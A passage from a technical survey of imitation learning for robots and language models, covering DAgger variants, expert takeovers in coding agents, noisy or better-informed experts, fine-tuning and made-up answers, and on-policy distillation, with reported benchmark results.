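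HG-DAgger's drawback is that someone has to watch constantly and react quickly. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) let the machine decide when the expert should take over, but use a different criterion from SafeDAgger's. They point out that a robot arm moving through empty space can differ a good deal from the expert without doing harm, whereas a small difference can ruin a grasp. In terms of the bound, SafeDAgger predicts where errors will occur but doesn't account for u, the harm they do.

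ThriftyDAgger asks a person for help when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several policies, trained on different samples of the expert's data, propose actions that differ too much. It counts as risky if a learned model estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there, even if the state is familiar. The trainer sets a budget, such as asking for help at 1 per cent of steps, and the method derives its thresholds from the states the robot has already visited. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is low.

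Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations, and cloning received extra demonstrations to match the average amount of human help.

| Method | Takeovers per training episode | Human actions per training episode | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
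| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer takeovers) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

SafeDAgger did no better than cloning, so asking for help isn't enough if the requests come at the wrong moments. ThriftyDAgger did best but used more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. Removing either of its two criteria reduced its successes to 49.

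Whether ThriftyDAgger is cheaper depends on how disruptive each takeover is. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the number of human actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in steps. Using the averages in the table, ThriftyDAgger costs about 0.88L + 43.6 per episode and SafeDAgger 3.89L + 19.8. ThriftyDAgger is the cheaper of the two if a switch costs more than about eight steps. Against HG-DAgger, the break-even point is about 38 steps, but the formula leaves out the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

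That time matters when one person supervises several robots. In a study with ten participants, each supervising three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and HG-DAgger's completed 5.1. Participants using ThriftyDAgger also played a memory game between requests, while those using HG-DAgger only watched. A test with a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs was less decisive. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10, and cloning in none.

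### Experts that take over from language models

Trainers have recently adapted these ideas to language-model agents, which work on a task over many turns. In software engineering, a turn consists of reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The state includes the current code and all the earlier turns. The expert is usually a stronger model, so fatigue isn't a problem, but running it costs money.

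In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students trained on demonstrations from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drift from that expert. They converted the students' and expert's histories into numerical representations and compared their distributions at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly.

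Their remedy is to let the student start a task and have the expert finish it. The expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. Unlike a single label in DAgger, this produces a finished attempt that unit tests can check. The trainer keeps only attempts that pass and have no long repetitive loops. It then trains the student on the expert's turns alone, with the student's turns kept as context.

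The main experiment tested a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Before the extra training, the student solved 31.2 per cent. Training on 3,000 complete expert demonstrations raised this to 36.0 per cent. Training instead on 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts, almost the same number of examples, raised it to 40.0 per cent, or 20 more issues than demonstrations alone. A score of 40 per cent on 500 issues has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

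Training the student to copy its own turns was harmful, even though the situations those turns produced were useful to learn from. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own part of each attempt, it solved only 31.8 per cent and lost almost all the gain. Training it on attempts it had completed successfully by itself made it much worse. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter student was unaffected by training on its own part of each attempt, but leaving the repetitive attempts in the data reduced its performance more. It then solved 11 per cent of a related set of issues, compared with 13.3 per cent before training.

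If distribution shift grows during a task, training on attempts where the expert took over later should help a model more. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrected attempts by the turn at which the expert took over and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on takeovers at turns 0 to 6 solved 31 per cent of tasks, compared with 32.4 per cent for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6 per cent for turns 16 to 30. The order is as expected, but such small differences could easily be due to chance.

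### DAgger with a teacher at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Either way, the teacher writes the turn it would have taken, and the student then learns to reproduce it. This needs only the teacher's text, so it would also work with a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available.

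The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Li and colleagues compared DAgger with SFT, on-policy distillation and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against each other. They also tried a takeover version, modelled on the related algorithm AggreVaTe, in which the student acts until a random turn and the teacher then finishes the task. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, excluding 34 that would not run on their system.

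| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Takeover version | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The fairest comparison is with on-policy distillation, which used the same number of rounds and rollouts per round, and the same training settings. With DAgger, the smaller student solved 18 more issues and the larger one 17 more. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a better start, because a weak student acting alone soon makes mistakes it can't recover from, and the teacher then gives feedback on attempts that are bound to fail. Trained on about 3,000 samples, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test issues with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation.

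The other comparisons are less even. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while DAgger used 2,338, so GRPO's poor result is little evidence against reinforcement learning. SFT used the 684 teacher attempts that had passed their tests, while DAgger collected up to 2,560 attempts and discarded only those that ended without a submitted solution. However, Li and colleagues also compared DAgger and SFT at equal numbers of training samples. On the same 100 issues, SFT solved at most 20 and then fell to 19, while DAgger rose to 26.

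They also found direct signs of distribution shift. During SFT, the reverse KL divergence from the teacher on the smaller student's own attempts fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop.

It is uncertain how much of this success is due to DAgger as Ross and colleagues designed it, because the student never had much control. The teacher's share of the turns started at 100 per cent, fell to 80 and then stayed at 60 for the last three of the five rounds. At 60 per cent, the student takes an average of fewer than two turns before the teacher steps in again, and the chance that it takes any given ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The data therefore contain many small departures from the teacher's behaviour but hardly any long stretches of the student acting alone. The original guarantee also requires β to tend to zero,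 which it doesn't do here. The takeover version did include long stretches and performed less well, but it still beat on-policy distillation by about five issues with each student.

### Can a teacher judge one step at a time?

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that step-by-step labelling is poorly suited to language-model agents. DAgger assumes that the expert can tell from the current state what to do next and that its answer is right. But whether an agent's search query or edit was good may become clear only many turns later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. The expert is also a language model and makes mistakes, which DAgger passes on to the learner unchecked.

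In SCoRe, the student first finishes its attempt. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole attempt, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step, and the student continues from there. The teacher can step in again if the student makes another mistake. A corrected attempt enters the training data only if the student then succeeds, which gives some assurance that the corrections were sound. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. The teacher used an average of 811 tokens for such a correction in mathematics and 1,260 in search tasks.

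A 7-billion-parameter student that cloned complete demonstrations from a 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 43.0 on eight mathematical and factual benchmarks. With supervised training on the corrected attempts instead, and the same number of training tasks, the student averaged 46.1. Adding reinforcement learning that started from just before the student's errors raised the score to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1.

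Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound in which the added cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, with no factor u. Their proof assumes that if the student acts as the teacher would, it incurs no more cost than the teacher usually does, even in a state that an earlier mistake produced. This excludes mistakes that later correct actions can't repair, such as driving the car into the ditch. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can make every later choice correctly and still fail.

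Li and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of the objection to unchecked labels, though the objection is reasonable. Their teacher labelled every turn without knowing how the attempt would end, and nobody checked whether the attempts solved their tasks. Students trained on these labels still did better than those trained by SFT on attempts that had passed the tests. Software may be a favourable case, since error messages and test results often show within a turn or two whether a step has worked. SCoRe's tests involved mathematics and web search, and neither study compared the two methods on the same tasks.

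## Checking whether the expert's advice suits the learner

Cloning and DAgger both assume that the expert's actions are worth copying and that the learner can copy them. But the expert may make random errors, the learner's model may be too small to do what the expert does, or the expert may act on information that the learner never receives. In each case, the learner's actions keep differing from the expert's labels however long it trains, so the cause can't be identified from the mismatch alone.

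Whether rollouts will help depends on why the expert's advice doesn't suit the learner. Labels on the learner's own states can make up for a careless expert. They can also help a small learner, mainly if it aims for the expert's results instead of copying every action. They can't supply information that the learner has no way of observing.

### When the expert makes random errors

A simple check for random errors is to show the expert the same state on several occasions. If the answers vary and some are clearly worse than others, the labels are noisy.

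Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model such an expert as a mixture. At each step, the expert follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

The learner only has access to this noisy expert, but its target is the performance of π*. If π* is deterministic, the number of fixed demonstrations it needs grows like

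(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log|Π| / ε,

where H is the horizon and ε is now the error allowed in matching the trajectories of π*. Without noise, the first factor is 1 and the horizon drops out, as in the result of Foster and colleagues. With 5 per cent noise, the factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 900 million for 400. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to fixed demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

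For example, suppose a maze has one route through it, and a wrong turn leads to places that reveal nothing about the route. A demonstration shows the 400th turn only if the expert got the previous 399 right. If the expert has a 5 per cent chance of error at each turn, that happens about once in 770 million demonstrations. But a learner that walks the maze itself can take the first 399 turns correctly every time once it knows them, then ask the expert about the next one. Each answer has the same 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so if the learner asks on five separate trips, the chance that most of the answers are wrong is about 1 in 860.

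Querying the expert on the learner's own states therefore removes the exponential growth. Under the general guarantee, the number of rollouts required grows like H² · log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²). At 5 per cent noise, and ignoring constants, this is about three times worse than the equally general guarantee for fixed demonstrations when the horizon is 100 steps, but about 100,000 times better when it is 400 steps. If π* is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions, as with typing errors, the number of rollouts need not grow with the horizon.

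The model assumes that the learner can represent π* and that the expert's errors are independent from one step to the next. Most of the results, though not the last, also assume that the learner knows η and ν. An expert with a fixed misconception violates the independence assumption because it gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again doesn't help.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) by writing the running total after each number. The noisy expert replaced each total with a random one with probability 0.2, and after its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 3 demonstrations in 1,000 were free of errors, and cloning failed even with three million demonstrations.

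Standard on-policy distillation also failed. The student sampled each total from its own probabilities, so it made errors too, and after an error the expert's feedback was random. Students reached perfect accuracy when they always wrote their most probable total during practice, a variant that Sriraman and colleagues call NAIL. For example, a student that imitates the noisy expert exactly might give each correct total a probability of 0.83. It would get all 31 totals right about 3 times in 1,000 by sampling, but every time by picking the most probable total.

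This noise was a deliberate worst case. In some milder settings, a little noise in the demonstrations helped cloning. Sriraman and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that noise exposes the learner to more varied states.

Their second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. They created the noise by raising the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the teacher solved 60 per cent of the problems. At temperature 4, it solved none and often produced gibberish. SFT and standard on-policy distillation from this noisy teacher each cut the student's score from 9 per cent to zero. NAIL still improved the student, but according to the paper's main text only the reverse-KL version did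 so, while according to its appendix both the forward and reverse versions did. Anyone using such a teacher could lower its temperature, so the test matters mainly for noise that nobody can switch off.

### Why an imitator can beat its experts

Cloning copes much better with errors if the rest of the demonstration stays useful. In chess, a player who blunders usually goes on to play sensible moves in the worse position. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, using only players rated below a set limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached ratings of around 1500 when they almost always chose their most probable move.

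Such a model can't beat the best of its experts if it samples moves in proportion to its probabilities, because it then reproduces the experts' average behaviour and its expected reward is the average of theirs. Choosing the most probable move instead amounts to a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different for each player. Across all their games, the best move is played 40 per cent of the time and each mistake 20 per cent, so the vote always picks the best move. If all three made the same mistake, it would be played 60 per cent of the time and the vote would always pick it.

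The experts' errors therefore have to differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the moves in its training data were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Voting helped largely by avoiding serious blunders in a few positions.

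*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a learner can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. The chess result is an example of denoising and isn't evidence that an imitator can find moves that none of its experts would play.

How a trainer should use noisy demonstrations therefore depends on what happens after an error. If the expert continues to act sensibly, cloning a varied group of experts and choosing the most probable action may be enough. If one error ruins everything that follows, the learner needs to ask for labels on the states it reaches when acting as well as it can.

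It is less clear how often noise explains the success of on-policy distillation in practice. Sriraman and colleagues offer it as a reason the method beats SFT even when teacher and student have the same architecture. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found no such advantage. They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert, then trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate it. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster. Both results can be right, because these students only had to match the expert, errors included, whereas Sriraman and colleagues aim for an expert with its errors removed. SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the model family, for example from a much stronger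 model that solved over 95 per cent of GSM8K.

### When the learner is too small to copy the expert

A trainer can test whether a learner is too small by training a larger model on the same demonstrations and comparing how well each reproduces them. If only the larger model reproduces them well, the smaller one probably can't represent the expert's policy.

Demonstrations that don't suit the learner can do harm even in a task with a single decision, where errors cannot compound. Suppose an expert solves equations by a shortcut 99 times in 100 and by a longer method once. Both methods give the right answer, but the student can only manage the longer one, so 99 of every 100 demonstrations are of no use to it. Zhang, Gai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations any learner needs grows in proportion to this kind of mismatch, here a factor of 100. With on-policy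 distillation, the student can practise the longer method as often as needed.

Whether the expert's feedback helps depends on what the expert prefers besides earning the reward. Zhang, Gai and colleagues give an example in which each action is a point on a plane and earns a reward if it lies above the horizontal axis. The expert's actions scatter around the point (−2, 2). One student can only move the centre of its actions along the vertical axis. On-policy distillation moves that centre to (0, 2), where 97.7 per cent of the student's actions earn the reward. A second student must keep the two coordinates of its centre equal. Distillation moves its centre to (0, 0), the closest it can get to the expert's, where only half its actions earn the reward. At (2, 2), it would have done as well as the first student.

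The choice of teacher can therefore matter a good deal. Zhang, Gai and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, which initially averaged 25.0 per cent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One teacher raised this average to 32.8 per cent and the other to 27.1 per cent.

The student's closest possible copy of the expert can also be hard to find. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when no candidate policy equals the expert's. Suppose one candidate drives like the expert on 999 trips in 1,000 but never makes one rare manoeuvre, and another drives at random. The first candidate gives any demonstration of that manoeuvre a probability of zero, so a single such demonstration makes its logarithmic loss infinite and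 training picks the random driver instead.

Even without such zeros, the squared Hellinger distance between learner and expert can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this in general, including those used when the learner acts and the expert labels. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but the researchers show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple family of models. Acting on its own states therefore does not solve this problem for a small learner that still tries to match the expert's whole distribution.

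It may not need to. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The two differed by about 30 percentage points both in answer length and in how often they used words such as "wait", but by only 5.5 points in their success rates on AIME problems.

### Learning what the expert's actions are worth

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OVI, in which the learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, Q_E(s, a). This function gives the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on.

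A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose a driver has two routes home that each take 20 minutes, and chooses between them based on the song on the radio. A learner would have to predict the driver's reaction to every song to copy their choices, but it only needs the travel times to know the value of each route.

The method rests on an identity that comes from handing over control one step at a time, as in the argument for DAgger's bound. If J now denotes expected total reward instead of cost, then

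J(expert) − J(learner) = Σ E[ Q_E(s, expert's action) − Q_E(s, learner's action) ],

where the sum runs over the steps and the states are those that the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know Q_E, but it has a set of candidate functions that includes it. At each step h of the task, OVI proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the policy learned so far up to step h and asks the expert for an action in each state reached.
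2. It finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest lead over the learner's.
3. It shifts the learner's probabilities towards actions that this candidate rates highly.
4. It repeats the previous two steps many times, averages the resulting policies and moves on to step h + 1.

If the expert ends up with no noticeable lead under any candidate, then it has none under Q_E, so the learner must do nearly as well as the expert. The learner never needs to observe a reward. However, the bound on the number of queries grows quickly. If the maximum total reward stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16.

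Fixed demonstrations aren't enough for this approach. Suppose two roads are equally good and the expert always takes the northern one. The southern road has a fork where one branch is a dead end, but no demonstration shows which. A learner that chooses by value takes each road half the time and guesses at the fork, so it fails on a quarter of its trips however many demonstrations it has. Asking the expert once at the fork would show it which branch to take. Viano and colleagues prove a failure of this size for a broad class of methods that derive their policies from values. They also prove that any method restricted to demonstrations can need more of them as the number of states grows, even with only two candidate value functions.

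The tests of OVI used four simple simulated control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. Cloning used 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI each had 10 rounds of labels on the learner's own trajectories. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger performed well in all four tasks, but they got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI outperformed both at every width and still performed well with 2 units per layer. An earlier value-based method that used only demonstrations generally declined faster than OVI.

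This is good evidence that a small learner benefits from combining its own states and value estimates, since DAgger used only the states and the earlier method used only the estimates. But the tasks were small, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI that learns one policy for all steps. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for distilling language models.

### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

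Suppose a visitor has to leave a room through one of two doors. The safe door is equally likely to be the left or the right, and a guide knows which it is. Choosing the safe door earns a reward of 1, and choosing the other earns 0. A sign on the wall also shows which door is safe, but reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. The guide never reads the sign because the guide already knows which door is safe.

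A visitor that clones the guide goes left half the time and right half the time, earning 0.5 on average. More demonstrations, a larger model or a more reliable guide would make no difference. Asking the guide for labels in this room doesn't help either, because half the labels are "left", half are "right", and none are "read the sign". A visitor that tries different actions and receives a score can discover that reading the sign earns 0.9.

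On-policy distillation might also lead the visitor to the sign, depending on the guide's habits. Suppose the guide reads the sign once in 100 visits and opens the wrong door with a small probability δ. Minimising forward KL averages the guide's probabilities over the two situations, so the visitor reads the sign 1 per cent of the time. Minimising reverse KL averages their logarithms, which lowers the probability of any action that the guide is very unlikely to take in one of the situations. The visitor then reads the sign about 5 per cent of the time if δ is 1 in 100, and about 83 per cent of the time if δ is 1 in a million. If the guide never reads the sign, this method cannot teach the visitor to read it.

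*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example with more steps. A student starts in the middle of a line and can see only a short distance. The goal is at one end, and the teacher knows which end. A student that copies the teacher steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 squares away and the student can see one square ahead, this takes an average of 81 steps, compared with 9 if it walked steadily in one direction. In the paper's experiments, students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. A trainer can bring the views closer by hiding the extra information from the teacher. A guide who didn't know which door was safe would read the sign, and the visitor could copy that.

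A learner with a memory can also go wrong by treating its own guesses as if the expert had made them. Suppose the visitor passes through ten rooms in a row, with the safe door on the same side in all of them. In the guide's demonstrations, a left turn in the first room is always followed by more left turns, because the guide knows which side is safe. A visitor that has learned this pattern picks a side at random in the first room and then keeps to it, even though its guess is no evidence of which side is safe.

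Labelling the states that the visitor itself reaches corrects this mistake. If the visitor goes left in the first room when the safe side is the right, the guide says "right" in the second room. Half of all labels after a left turn are therefore "right", so the visitor learns that its guess carried no information about the safe side. If a wrong door lets in a cold draught, the visitor can also learn to switch sides when it feels one. This may partly explain why Gawas and colleagues found DAgger most useful when the expert knew about future events and the learner did not.

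Hidden information can also make a bad action look good. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline records, where ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays. A learner that doesn't know the season may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. For imitating an expert, Shao recommends policies that use past states and actions, which may reveal some of what the expert knew. If the missing information is as simple as a calendar, it is easier to give it to the learner.

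### Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teach a model to make them up?

The guide example supports a common worry about SFT. Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a language model on questions about when obscure people were born. The writer of the answers looked them up in a register, but the model is given only the name. If it has no other information about the person, it can reduce its loss only by spreading its probability over the years that the name makes plausible. Since every demonstration states a year and none says "I don't know", the model learns to state one too. When it answers, it picks a plausible year and presents it as fact.

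This argument shows what the loss rewards, but the size of the effect has to be measured. With enough repetition, the model may memorise the dates in the training set and answer those questions correctly. The harm would come on other questions, if the model carries over the habit of answering whether or not it knows. A model that answered every question before fine-tuning has little caution to lose. A fair test would fine-tune two copies of a model on equal numbers of examples, one on facts the model already gets right and one on facts it doesn't. It would then count wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately on new questions.

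The model's own rollouts can show which demonstrations suit it. Before fine-tuning, the trainer can ask the model each question ten times. If the model is usually right, the demonstration is safe to use. If it almost never is, the trainer can replace the demonstration's answer with "I don't know", or add the relevant page of the register to the prompt.

Reinforcement learning helps only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and the other two earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". If a wrong answer earns −c instead, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)c. Guessing is then better than saying "I don't know" only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is one half for c = 1 and three quarters for c = 3.

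## Training a language model on its own text with a teacher's scores

On-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them, takes little compute and often works well. But it depends on how good the teacher's predictions are partway through a solution the student wrote.

### How the scoring works

Thinking Machines builds the method from ordinary reinforcement-learning code by replacing the reward. One training step goes as follows:

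1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. This takes a single pass, which costs much less than writing an answer.
3. For each token y in state s, the software computes the signal A = log π_T(y | s) − log π_S(y | s), where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_S the student's.
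4. The update makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write in a state, the signal is minus the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. The loss to be minimised is therefore

L = E[ Σ KL( π_S(· | s_t) ‖ π_T(· | s_t) ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an answer and the average over answers that the student writes.

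Suppose the student writes "so" at a point where it gave that word a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The signal is ln 0.02 − ln 0.40 ≈ −3.0, so training makes "so" less likely there. If the only other options are "and" and "but", the full picture might look like this:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
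| so | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.0 |
| and | 0.59 | 0.38 | −0.4 |
| but | 0.01 | 0.60 | +4.1 |

The teacher scores "but" highest, but 99 times in 100 the student will write "and" or "so" and receive a negative signal. That signal doesn't identify a better word. Song and Zheng explain that it raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities. A penalty on "so" therefore raises the score of "and" 59 times as much as that of "but", because the student is 59 times as likely to write "and". If the student never wrote "but", it would never get the positive signal. This is one reason to start with SFT, which can teach the student to use new tokens.

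The teacher scores each token, so a 4,000-token solution yields 4,000 signals, whereas an answer key yields one mark for the whole solution. These scores can also locate a mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin the misleading lines of thought, and none to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

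Each token's signal leaves out the token's effect on later ones, although an early word can lead the student to make mistakes later. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the alternative of adding all later signals to each token's own. This would correctly minimise the divergence between whole answers, but the updates would be much noisier. The paper's worst-case bound on the variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square when each token uses only its own signal. For an answer ten times as long, the bound rises 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold. Thinking Machines tried giving some weight to later tokens and found no benefit.

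### Origins, scores and costs

Two methods from 2023 brought this idea to language models. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the trainer vary both the share of student-written training text and the divergence used at each token. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse KL divergence over whole answers, so it takes later tokens into account. The approach has since spread to large models. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 as recent releases that include a stage of on-policy distillation alongside SFT and reinforcement learning.

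Thinking Machines reports that the Qwen team compared two ways to continue training after SFT on a teacher's text. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

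Thinking Machines then ran its own version with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70 per cent. Extrapolating from the SFT scores suggests that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation took a ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's demonstrations already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them first.

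The Qwen team measured the tenfold saving over reinforcement learning, so that result is more solid than the comparison with SFT, which rests on an extrapolation. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the seven-point lead over reinforcement learning amounts to about two problems. The compute figures also leave out the teacher's training, which included reinforcement learning. The teacher that Thinking Machines actually used was the finished version of the student's own base model, an unusually close match.

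Other comparisons suggest that the benefit of on-policy distillation depends on how much better the teacher is than the student. In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that averaged 61.3 on eight mathematics benchmarks to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student that averaged 24.8 before training. SFT raised the student's average to 33.2, the reinforcement-learning method GRPO to 34.4 and on-policy distillation to 41.2. In the tests by Jiang, Xu and colleagues, the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student was already strong, averaging 33.3 on five harder benchmarks. Distillation raised its average to 35.8 and GRPO to 37.1.

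### When the teacher inherits a mistake

Fu and colleagues describe three ways in which the sampled-token signal can fail:

- **Imbalance.** Most tokens get a negative signal, so the few with a positive one have a large influence. Some of these are fillers that contribute little to the solution.
- **Unreliable guidance.** The student's text can reach places that the teacher would rarely reach, where its probabilities say little about whether the solution is going well. In one example, the student gets stuck repeating itself, and the teacher also gives the repeated tokens a high probability, so the loop goes almost unpunished.
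- **Mismatched tokens.** The two models may split the same text differently. If the student writes the marker that opens its reasoning in three pieces and the teacher would split it elsewhere, the teacher gives the student's pieces a low probability although the text is identical.

Mismatched tokens are a technical fault that a trainer can find and remove. Unreliable guidance from the teacher is harder to deal with because it comes from training on the student's own text, which the method does by design.

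In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well teachers continue such text. They gave the teacher the first part of a student's attempt and had it finish the solution. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five sets of competition problems.

| Share of the attempt that the teacher inherits | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
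|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| 25% | 32.8 | 40.3 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| 75% | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 36.5 |
| *The student working alone* | *12.5* | *29.6* |

The student's average score is the right comparison for every row, because it doesn't change when the student finishes its own partial attempts: the results are ordinary student attempts. The first teacher's lead over its student therefore shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9, and the second's from 17.1 to 6.9. A teacher that continued its own partial attempts would likewise keep its full accuracy, so the teachers' drop in accuracy probably isn't just an effect of longer text. Standard distillation still raised the first student's score by 19 points, but the second's by only 0.6.

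These averages mix right and wrong attempts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their teacher was the same model as the student, except that its prompt also contained the reference solution. Its accuracy held steady or improved when it continued from more of a correct attempt, but fell when it continued from more of a wrong one, even with the solution in its prompt. Sriraman and colleagues studied an extreme case of this decline, a noisy expert whose feedback became random after one error.

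Even a teacher that can detect a mistake can't demonstrate a full correction in this set-up. Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 = 54". The teacher might split its probability equally between "Wait", which begins a correction, and carrying on. The student carries on 99 times in 100 and receives a mild penalty of ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ −0.7 for doing so. The teacher may favour "Wait" again at the next token, but by then the student has continued one word further from its mistake. Jiang, Xu and colleagues point out that the training signal can repeatedly favour the start of a correction without ever covering the rest. The student may learn to write "Wait" more often, but it has to work out the rest of the correction by itself.

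### Falling loss and falling accuracy

A low reverse KL divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour, which is why Thinking Machines calls the measure "unhackable". But once the text contains a mistake, the teacher can also assign high probability to a wrong continuation, so a student can lower its loss without solving more problems.

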